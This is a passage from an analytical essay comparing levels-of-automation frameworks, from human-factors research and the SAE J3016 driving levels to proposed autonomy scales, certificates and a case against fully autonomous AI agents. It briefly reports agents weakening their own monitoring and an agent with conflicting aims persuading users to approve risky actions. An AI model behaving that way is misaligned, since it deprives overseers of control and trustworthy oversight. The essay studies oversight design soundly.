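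If the boundary between analysis and choice is real, an approval prompt comes after the agent has crossed it. An agent that explains a fault and leaves the repair to the programmer stays on the safer side. An agent that proposes the repair and waits for a click has already done most of the choosing, even though the programmer makes the final decision. This is a reason to rate analysis and choice separately, whether or not the ten levels are kept.

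### The dispute over levels

Contributors to a 2018 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* debated how useful such scales are. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber, who had helped devise the 1999 scale. Kaber objected that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that the models behind the levels might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still thought the levels handy and did not want to discard them without a replacement. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) again proposed describing people's responses to each level and building more detailed scales from those descriptions.

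In reply, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their own reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that refinement would help. They wrote that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, the concepts themselves were probably at fault, and that the lack of an alternative was no reason to keep them.

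Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Of the other four, one found that routine performance was worse with more automation, one found that it was better, and two found no difference. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, also tested people after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. The evidence that automation leaves people less able to cope with failure thus came almost entirely from novices doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels of automation may predict performance in simple work.

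Some practitioners had already stopped using levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots but later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in many combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried levels in daily operation. The same problem applies to coding agents, whose users can combine separate settings for files, commands and network access.

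### The control-room experiment

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, by hand and with three degrees of computer support. More automation did not reduce workload or make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness rose rather than fell. The experiment was part of a long programme, and the slides for *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) list simulator studies going back to 1997.

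Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant. The computer support kept working, so the crews never had to cope without it.
- The test of situation awareness asked which measurements were important, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
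- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and the researchers gave this too little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure.

Endsley later agreed with all of these except the first, because many real accidents also begin with a fault outside the automation. She added that every scenario contained a faulty valve, so the crews probably expected one after the first scenario. The crews also had no competing tasks.

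Given these objections, the experiment cannot show that the trade-off is absent in control rooms. The small number of crews could explain why some effects did not appear, but it cannot explain the statistically significant rise in situation awareness. To dispute that result, the critics depend on their objection to the test. That objection is stronger, because the crews answered the questions after each scenario had ended, when they might already have worked out what was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still informative and that effects outside the laboratory are probably very small. A larger experiment could test this, particularly if it used statistics that directly measure the evidence for "no effect".

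Endsley also relies on a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, in which she classed 58% as cases where pilots had lost track of the situation or were no longer sufficiently involved. The review shows that experienced professionals have this problem, but not that higher levels of automation cause it more often, because it leaves out flights on which automation worked or prevented an accident. Endsley's earlier article *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a "conundrum" in which operators become less able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Reliability also makes this claim harder to test, because experiments must run long enough to include rare failures.

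Despite the dispute, later writers often treat the trade-off as settled. For example, Johnson's (2025) paper on human-centred industry cites the 2014 meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs".

### From control rooms to language models

Neither the 18 experiments nor the nuclear simulator involved a language model. In the meta-analysis, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which the person did the task by hand. A language model more often produces a plausible wrong answer, which the user has to notice before taking over. Its failures may therefore do more harm than the older results suggest. The companion chatbot hardly fits the experiments' design, because its user has no manual version of the task to go back to.

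The coding agent would be easier to test. Researchers could give experienced programmers four versions of the same agent: one that suggests a command, one that runs it after approval, one that runs it unless vetoed, and one that runs it and reports afterwards. The agent would make a serious mistake in a few tasks and work normally in the rest. The researchers would then compare speed and quality on the normal tasks with how often the programmers caught the mistakes and how well they repaired them. The mistakes would have to be rare, since people often miss the first one and do better once they expect more. Anthropic's usage data cannot replace this experiment because users chose their own approval settings, so a difference in results might come from the users rather than the settings.

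## Driving automation levels and what they assume

Several scales for AI agents take their levels from a car industry standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The engineering association SAE International first issued the standard in 2014. A tenth-anniversary review, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how it began as a common vocabulary and later came to focus more on the roles of people. The 2021 edition is still current, but work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

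The 1978 list for undersea machines classifies automation by how much of a single decision the computer handles, while J3016 divides the whole task of driving into parts and classifies automation by who does each one.

### The parts of driving

The dynamic driving task is everything a person or system must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic choices, such as where to go and when to set off, so a passenger who types in a destination is not driving.

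Watching the road and reacting to it is called object and event detection and response. For example, a driver or system doing this notices a cyclist, recognises what it is, prepares to slow down and then does so.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. It may drive only in the port and on that route, and only in the daytime.

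Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A person may take over the driving or stop the car, or the system may stop the car itself. The car stops to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that makes a crash less likely when the trip cannot or should not continue. It might pull onto the hard shoulder, for example, but after some failures the best available option is to stop in the lane, where the risk can still be considerable.

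Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A system may handle a motorway traffic jam well but be unable to get around a crash scene.

### How the six levels follow

Five questions are enough to place a feature:

1. Does it control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If it controls neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the detecting and responding? If not, it is at Level 2.
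4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
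| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation, because it intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Old-fashioned cruise control doesn't count either, since it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the car in front, is Level 1.

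The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2 the driver has to supervise all the time. At Level 3 the person can stop supervising but must be receptive, meaning able to notice and respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. At Level 4 the person can fall asleep. If a driverless taxi at this level develops a fault, it might switch on its hazard lights, pull over and call for help.

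Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the conditions under which the car can drive itself. A Level 5 car can go anywhere in its region that a typically skilled driver could reasonably go, although it may still have to pull over and wait out a blizzard.

### What the levels leave open

SAE International calls its levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are only names, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, nor is it necessarily harder to build. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades on closed tracks where little can go wrong, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. But "nominal" is slightly inaccurate, because the levels are ordered from 0 to 4, with each step giving the system a larger share of the driving.

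The levels are also "technical rather than legal". They describe the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what the parties actually do. A person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the one supposed to take over, and the standard does not settle whether that person is liable for a crash. Lawmakers need their own criteria, such as the UK's legal test for self-driving.

The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it intended the feature to do, not on a measurement, because no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A car designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 if it meets one road it can't manage, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every trip. The level therefore doesn't describe what the car has been shown to do or how much autonomy it exercises. It is closest to the definition from Feng and colleagues, who also base autonomy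 on design.

SAE International's J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" because, according to SAE, people use it inconsistently. SAE says a car that depends on outside communication for important functions should be called cooperative rather than autonomous. It also says that even the most advanced systems are not self-governing, which is the legal meaning of autonomy, because they follow algorithms and their users' commands. A scale of autonomy based on J3016 therefore adds a concept that SAE deliberately left out.

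### Objections from within driving

Level 3 requires a person who has stopped watching the road to resume driving at short notice. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed. The simulated car drove itself and prompted them to take over when nothing was wrong. Drivers who had been watching the system took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and drivers who had been reading took between 3.2 and 21 seconds. The readers were slower overall, although the slowest response came from a driver who had been watching. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

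Nobody in that experiment had to hurry, so the longest times don't show how people would respond in an emergency. *"Take Over!"* (Gold et al., 2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, they reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. On average, drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment, which suggests that laboratory studies may underestimate takeover times for drivers who have not had to take over in months.

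J3016 sets no fixed warning time. Under the standard, the request to take over should come early enough for the driver to respond appropriately, and the system should keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Several seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers in the simulator. Some cars stop in their lane if nobody responds, but Level 3 features don't have to do this.

A second objection is that numbered levels make driving automation look like a race. The Next Web (2021) compared them to video game levels, which players complete one after another until they win. The article criticised labels such as "Level 2+", which has no agreed meaning, and complained that nobody enforces the definitions. It also reported that Honda had announced the first car with Level 3 certification, which a Japanese ministry had granted, and asked whether other countries would accept the certification.

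One car can have features at several levels, such as adaptive cruise control (Level 1), motorway assistance (Level 2), a traffic jam feature (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4). SAE International therefore assigns levels to features rather than vehicles, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. This is logical, but the driver has to remember which feature is on. Someone who can safely read while the traffic jam feature is on has to watch the road again if the car switches to motorway assistance.

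Defenders of the levels can answer that each one defines who must be ready to act. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide on the website of the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, describes the levels by what the person in the car must do. At Levels 0 to 2, you are driving. At Level 3, you are not driving, but you may have to take over to keep the trip safe. At Level 4, you may have to take over to reach your destination, but not for safety. At Level 5, you never have to take over. The guide treats a feature's level and its operational design domain together as a promise from the developer to the public.

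This is a good answer to the talk of a race, because a Level 2 feature gives the driver a different job and is not simply an unfinished Level 4. It is a weaker answer to the evidence on takeovers, because people may know exactly what their job is and still be unable to do it in time. No test can confirm a level, so the public has to trust the developer's promise.

### The scale for data agents

At least two groups of researchers have adapted the driving levels for AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use them for one part of a wider profile. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete scale for just one kind of agent, which uses a language model to manage databases, prepare data or analyse it. Zhu and colleagues worried that the term "data agent" covered both simple question-answering tools and systems that run whole projects, much as "self-driving" had once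 covered very different cars.

| Level | Who plans the work | Who carries it out | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Does everything |
| L1 | Person | Person, with answers or code from the agent | Uses and checks what the agent supplies |
| L2 | Person | Agent, within the person's plan | Manages the overall process |
| L3 | Agent | Agent | Supervises |
| L4 | Agent, which also finds the problems to work on | Agent | Receives the results |
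| L5 | Agent, which also invents new methods | Agent | None |

The scale keeps J3016's six levels, with almost the same names, and the idea that each level gives the person a different role. It replaces "automation" with "autonomy", a word the car engineers had rejected. A follow-up, *Data Agents* (2026), uses the same six levels.

In the middle of the scale, the biggest difference between data agents and cars is how much supervision Level 3 requires. If a company asks an L3 data agent to find out why customers are leaving, the agent chooses the data, cleans it, analyses it and writes a report while an analyst supervises. A car requires constant supervision at Level 2, but at Level 3 the person may look away until the system signals that it needs help. An analyst who knew the car levels could wrongly conclude that an L3 data agent does not need watching.

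The top two levels measure something different from the lower ones. An L4 agent might notice that customers are switching from subscriptions to one-off purchases and start investigating without being asked. The equivalent in a car would be choosing the destination, which J3016 excludes from the driving task even at Level 5. The agent scale's L5 measures capability, since it requires an agent to invent new methods. An agent that devised a new statistical method while an analyst checked every step would have no obvious place on the scale.

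Zhu and colleagues judged in their survey that no system had fully reached L3. The closest systems could plan their own work but still relied mostly on ready-made tools and covered only some of the tasks. This judgement was partly about breadth, which J3016 does not require, so a car feature can reach Level 4 even if it works only in a single car park.

The level definitions do not include fallback, an operational design domain or a minimal risk condition. Suppose a supplier starts reporting prices in a different currency, and an L4 agent concludes overnight that revenue has collapsed. The agent is in charge at that level, but the scale does not specify whether it has to detect the change, when it should stop or whom it should alert. Zhu and colleagues list such data changes as a research challenge, but an agent's level does not depend on how it handles them. Leaving these concepts out would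 be reasonable if they made no sense for language systems, so each is worth trying on the four test systems.

### A task that a person can hand over

J3016 can describe handing over "the entire driving task" because it first excludes strategic choices from that task. The phone agent's small refunds can be separated in a similar way. The shop sets the refund policy, and the agent does the whole job of looking up the order, applying the policy and paying. The job ends when the customer has the money.

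The coding agent's task has a clear start and often a clear end, such as when a bug is fixed and the tests pass. But strategic choices keep coming up during the work. For example, the choice may be between a quick fix and one that changes how the program stores its data for years to come. A driver can choose a destination before setting off, but a programmer may not discover that there is a choice to make until the agent is halfway through the task.

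The mail agent's task is broader than it looks, because a reply could accept an invitation, promise a discount or end a friendship. Its owner could separate these decisions from the routine work by allowing the agent only to confirm appointments. Without a rule like this, the agent may commit its owner to things the owner never considered.

A person who wants company from a companion chatbot can't delegate the conversation and come back for the result, because they want to take part in it. The user supplies half of the conversation and is also the person it affects. A car, by contrast, can do all the driving without the passenger's help.

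### Operating conditions for open-ended language

Nobody can list every traffic situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that an operational design domain sets boundaries in an open environment, and that testers then try to cover the essential scenarios within them. Being unable to list every sentence a user might write is therefore no reason to give up on operational design domains for chatbots.

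*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes such domains for AI systems in general, including models that handle images as well as text. It observes that most audits cover a system's general properties but not where or by whom it will be used. Categories such as road type and weather are of little use here, so the paper calls for new ones, including the field of application and the people involved.

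A driving feature at Level 3 or 4 needs a description of its conditions, but it also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. Ordinary software can do this for some conditions on language agents. It can compare a refund with the $50 limit before any money moves, keep the coding agent inside one folder and stop the mail agent from writing to strangers.

Conditions that depend on the meaning of what a caller says are harder to enforce. The shop may want its phone agent to handle ordinary complaints but not reports of injuries. A caller who wants a refund for a kettle might mention only in passing that it burned her hand. The call is then outside the agent's domain, but the agent will detect this only if its model classifies the remark as a report of an injury.

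The companion chatbot depends almost entirely on conditions of this kind. Its developer could specify that it is for adults who want company and are not in crisis. A user can leave that domain mid-sentence, or start outside it and hide the fact. Driving features also face borderline cases. In one of J3016's examples, a feature keeps driving through a short stretch of faded lane markings but prompts the driver to take over if the markings stay unclear for longer. The car's sensors can detect the markings directly, whereas the chatbot can detect a user's age or crisis only from what the user chooses to type.

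### The person who takes over

J3016 assumes that the person who takes over at Level 3 is qualified, able to drive and receptive to a request to intervene. The programmer using the coding agent may well meet equivalent conditions if they are at the computer. Taking over is slower than in a car, because the programmer has to understand what the agent has changed before continuing by hand. This delay usually does little harm, since a half-finished code repair, unlike a car on a motorway, can wait for an hour.

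The phone agent can pass a difficult call to a member of staff if the shop is open and someone is free. The customer is on the line throughout but can't take over because they have no access to orders or payments. The mail agent's owner could answer any message themselves, but may be asleep when a difficult one arrives.

J3016 also describes remote assistance, which requires less of a person than a takeover and suits language agents well. If a Level 4 vehicle stops in front of a large object, a person in an office might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to drive on. The vehicle still does all the driving. Similarly, an employee could tell the phone agent whether a receipt is valid and leave the rest of the call to it.

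When a conversation with the companion chatbot goes wrong, the user is the only person present. An annoyed user can change the subject or close the app, but a user in despair needs help, so making them the fallback would be like asking an injured passenger to drive. The company could employ people to step in, much as J3016 allows a remote person to take over a Level 3 car. But nobody at the company is following this chatbot's conversations, so anyone who stepped in would have to read the earlier conversation and win the user's trust.

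### A safe state to stop in

For many agents, the equivalent of parking at the roadside is to leave the task unfinished. The phone agent can leave the money where it is and arrange for someone to call back, and the mail agent can leave a message unanswered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this design for high-stakes work, on the grounds that an agent that asks for clarification or abstains is better than one that is confidently wrong.

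Stopping is safe only if the situation stays as it is while the agent waits. The coding agent can usually stop between two edits without harm. If it stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may be in both and others in neither, so it has to finish or reverse the move before it can stop safely. The mail agent can also cause harm by stopping if the message it leaves unanswered contains a deadline.

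Suppose a user tells the companion chatbot late at night that she can't go on. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject or doesn't reply at all, she may take it as a rejection by the one partner she had confided in. Her condition can also get worse while the chatbot is silent. Neither refusal nor silence is a stable state in the sense that J3016 requires. Refusing may still be better than a harmful answer, just as stopping in a live traffic lane may be better than driving on without brakes.

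The "limp-home mode" described in J3016 fits this case better. A Level 4 car may enter this mode while it performs its fallback, and it then keeps moving with limits on its speed and movements. A chatbot could similarly keep replying but stop any role-play, give the number of a crisis line and encourage the user to contact somebody she trusts. Whether such replies help is a question for clinical research. The chatbot also has no equivalent of the place where the car can stop, so it can only continue until another person takes over.

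### Driving levels for the four test systems

J3016 does not apply to software of this kind, but its questions lead to rough equivalents:

| | Closest driving level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phone agent, refund up to $50 | 4 | It handles the whole refund, and can leave the money alone if something goes wrong |
| Coding agent, approvals on | 2 | The programmer has to check each command |
| Coding agent, approvals off | 3 or 4 | It works alone, and the level depends on whether it can always stop safely by itself |
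| Mail agent | 4, if its design includes leaving difficult messages alone | Nobody has to be available while it runs |
| Companion chatbot | None | It replies without supervision, but neither the system nor a person can provide the fallback |

Needing a member of staff to issue larger refunds does not lower the phone agent's level, because nothing dangerous happens if no one is available. *Driving Automation Definitions* similarly distinguishes between taking over to reach a destination and taking over to stay safe. However, the rating assumes that the agent recognises the calls it should not handle, such as the one about the kettle.

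The mail agent's level depends on whether its instructions include a fallback, which its owner may never have thought about. If the instructions tell it to answer every message, it has no fallback of its own, and its owner can't provide one while asleep. It would then fail the requirements of both Level 3 and Level 4, even when running exactly as its owner set it up.

The companion chatbot does not belong at Level 5 just because it replies to anything at any hour and nobody checks what it writes. A Level 5 car has an unlimited operational design domain because it can drive wherever a competent driver could, and it can bring itself to a safe stop when conditions are too difficult even for that driver. The chatbot accepts every subject only because nobody has set a limit.

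## Levels defined by the user's role

The driving levels divide steering, watching and fallback between a driver and a system. An agent's work rarely has such fixed parts, so Feng and colleagues sort agents by the user's role while the agent works. The user can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer.

| Level and role | Who plans | Who can take control | When the agent contacts the user |
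|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | User | The user has control throughout | To offer help, or to get approval for something it suggests |
| 2: collaborator | Both | The user can take over at any time and hand work back | Often, to share out tasks, report progress or get past an obstacle |
| 3: consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | The agent may keep control, but the user can pause it and request changes | To ask for expertise, preferences or missing information |
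| 4: approver | Agent | The user can only approve or refuse certain actions | For consequential actions, passwords and failures it can't resolve |
| 5: observer | Agent | The user can only shut the agent down | Never |

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent at each of the five levels would handle the earlier research request about the economic impact of generative AI. At every level, the agent can browse the web, operate programs on the user's computer, run code and write documents.

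At Level 1, the user decides to read some reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report at the click of a button, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts working with the data.

At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't open an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over.

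At Level 3, the user can't edit the plan directly, so they ask the agent to leave out the data analysis until they have seen its research questions, and the agent rewrites the plan. The agent also asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and make it redo a step.

The Level 4 agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. Before it starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. It later asks for an access key to an analysis tool and, if the user has none, changes the analysis to avoid the tool. It proposes a report in bullet points and asks the user to confirm, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the report should achieve.

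The Level 5 agent does everything from the first search to the final rewrite and works around each obstacle by itself. The user can read a log of its activity.

These steps measure different things. Between Levels 2 and 3 the user may lose the ability to take over, between Levels 3 and 4 the agent's questions become narrower, and at Level 5 the user loses all influence except the off switch. An agent can therefore fall between levels. For example, an agent that never asks the user anything but accepts new instructions while it works is too independent for Level 4, but Level 5 doesn't allow such instructions. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose would still place it at Level 5 if it succeeded without help.

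### Roles in the four test systems

The coding agent with approvals on fits Level 2 best, because the agent chooses the commands and the programmer can take over the files at any time. The name of the Level 4 role can mislead here, since the programmer approves commands throughout the session, but a Level 4 agent asks for approval only at selected points. Level 1 requires approval before each action, but there the user also does the planning.

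When the programmer switches approvals off, the agent moves to Level 3 if it still asks about preferences, or to Level 4 if it asks only when it is stuck. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes commands in Codex and Claude Code that allow even less contact by keeping the agent working until it meets a condition, such as making a web page usable in under a second. The programmer's main job is then to choose a condition that software can check, and none of the five roles describes that job well.

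As on the 1978 scale, the phone agent's level depends on whose role counts. The user is whoever makes the initial request, here the caller. The caller answers questions and states preferences but can't take over, which suggests Level 3. The staff who handle refunds above $50 didn't make the request, so their involvement doesn't affect the level. If the shop counts as the user, the agent is at Level 4, because it turns to staff only when it reaches its limit. The shop's manager would probably find the Level 4 rating more useful.

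The mail agent is closest to Level 5. It never contacts its owner, who can read the sent messages and switch it off. The owner has more influence than Level 5 strictly allows, since they can rewrite the instructions between runs. If they told the agent to ask whenever it was unsure, it would drop to Level 4. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues rate a similar product, Zapier Agents, at Levels 3 to 4 because it runs in the background but consults the user about obstacles and ambiguities.

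The scale leaves out the people who receive the mail agent's replies, because they are not its users. The agent stays at Level 5 whether it confirms a lunch with the owner's sister or sends wrong information to 500 customers.

The companion chatbot does nothing until the user writes, so it is at Level 1, where Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat. At Level 1, the user is an operator who directs a piece of work, but a companion chatbot has no work for the user to plan or take over. The chatbot can also lead the conversation, for instance by bringing up the user's absent brother every evening. Feng and colleagues consider Level 1 suitable for high-stakes work because the user is so closely involved. That reasoning fails for a companion because its replies reach the user unchecked.

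### Levels of 30 deployed agents

Staufer and colleagues published their survey in February 2026, with Feng among the researchers. They rated the agents as they stood at the end of 2025:

| Kind of agent | Number | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use |

The individual ratings are less consistent than the summary. The AI Agent Index rates Claude Code at Levels 1 to 4 and ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4, although it counts both as chat agents. It places the ordinary version of Perplexity, an AI search product, at Level 2 and Perplexity's Deep Research feature at Level 5. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, is at Levels 2 to 4. A buyer therefore can't reliably infer an agent's level from the kind of product it is.

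For Claude Code, the range reflects the user's settings, from plan mode at the low end to automatic approval at the high end. A range covering four of the five levels is accurate but of little use to a regulator. It also doesn't show which setting most people use, which can change while the range stays the same, as may have happened when auto mode became the default in 2026.

The first figure for business agents, Levels 1 to 2, is for the AI assistance a person receives while building an agent. The second, Levels 3 to 5, is for the finished agent at work, so the two figures don't show one agent gaining autonomy. On the Salesforce platform, for example, the design tool is at Level 1 and the resulting agent is at Level 3.

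HubSpot's Breeze agents need approval for their actions by default, but a customer can build one that starts when a record changes and runs without approval. Staufer and colleagues rate such an agent at Level 5. Breeze is also one of the four products for which they found no documented way to stop an agent. The only control Level 5 requires is an off switch, so Breeze either has an undocumented one or doesn't properly fit any level.

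The researchers based their ratings on documentation, demonstrations and the products' own interfaces, and ran no experiments. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. For platforms that build agents, the researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so the results describe what is possible more than what is typical. They included only agents that could reach at least Level 2, so the survey can't show how common less autonomous products are.

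According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A high level of autonomy is a reason to ask for safety tests, but the public had no such results for the other nine.

### Grading the program instead of the user

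*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rates agents by how much of the program the model controls. The researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and adapted the scale from earlier work there.

| Kind of system | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | The whole course of the program |
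| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the details it receives | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

The two scales disagree about the test systems:

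| | User's role | Model's control |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Level 1, loosely | Simple processor |
| Phone agent | Level 3 or 4 | Multi-step agent |
| Coding agent, approvals on | Level 2 | Fully autonomous agent |
| Coding agent, approvals off | Level 3 or 4 | Fully autonomous agent |
| Mail agent | Level 5 | Multi-step agent |

The coding agent ranks above the mail agent in the right-hand column because it can write and run new code, while the mail agent uses only the functions its developer supplied. It ranks lower in the middle column because a programmer is usually nearby, whereas nobody is watching the mail agent. The right-hand column is more useful for deciding which technical restrictions to build in, and the middle column is more useful for assessing the risk that mistakes will go unnoticed.

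The coding agent's top rating is also debatable. Mitchell and colleagues' written definition of full autonomy is narrower than their table, because it covers only systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that must stay inside one folder or wait for approval would not qualify. The table and the definition are therefore inconsistent for one of the most widely used kinds of agent.

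### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and asked how each would be affected as people gave up more control. They drew on research, industry surveys, news reports and product marketing. Some benefits increase with autonomy, since a more independent agent can save its user more time. But many risks also increase, and the researchers are most concerned about safety, because safety failures can kill people.

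This alone doesn't show where to draw the line, since both benefits and risks rise gradually. The best reason for drawing it at the top level comes from their discussion of security. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create a security breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset this risk, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that people can override.

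Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for having a person check before an irreversible act. But those computers were not writing new code, so the example counts more against an unsupervised agent at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 than against the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' own scale, where agents do write new code.

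Some supporters of full autonomy say it could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. This is a reasonable answer to the second group, because the promised benefits don't obviously depend on removing every human control. It is a weaker answer to the first group, who think human involvement can itself cause mistakes.

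Feng and colleagues take that possibility more seriously. They agree that the risks of a Level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two exceptions. In one, the information is so complex that a user would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. Developers could test whether the first exception applies by comparing results with and without a user.

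The case for the ban depends on which definition it uses. If it covers every agent that writes and runs code, "no clear benefit" is hard to defend, because programmers use such agents every day. Few people would object to banning only agents that can escape human limits, but developers would need to know in advance which agents those are. OpenAI's reports of agents weakening their own monitoring suggest that developers can get this wrong.

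### Autonomy certificates

Instead of a ban, Feng and colleagues propose the autonomy certificates mentioned earlier, which would cap each agent's level. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The developer submits a working agent for private testing, together with an autonomy case, which is an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher.
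2. The certifying body runs its own tests.
3. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

The certificates are modeled on safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe under stated conditions. Testers could use a certificate to decide which part of an agent to examine, such as long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5, or the timing of its questions at Levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. In a group of only Level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

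An autonomy case is easier to make if separate software holds every command until the programmer approves it, because the certifier can inspect that software. It is harder to make if a Level 4 agent has to recognise consequential actions by itself, because the certifier can test only a sample of the situations the agent will meet. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A short test would probably miss this.

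A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new database-editing tool, which creates new occasions for the agent to ask permission. Renewal might be quicker after a minor update.

Customers make many of these changes themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, and that nine business products let customers choose between models from different companies. If connecting a tool voids the certificate, many customers will void theirs soon after installing the product, but otherwise the certificate may no longer describe the agent they use.

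User settings are a separate problem because they are not on the list. A programmer can switch off the coding agent's approval requests without changing its model, prompts, tools or environment. A Level 2 certificate would then seem to remain valid while the agent worked at Level 3 or 4, above its certified maximum.

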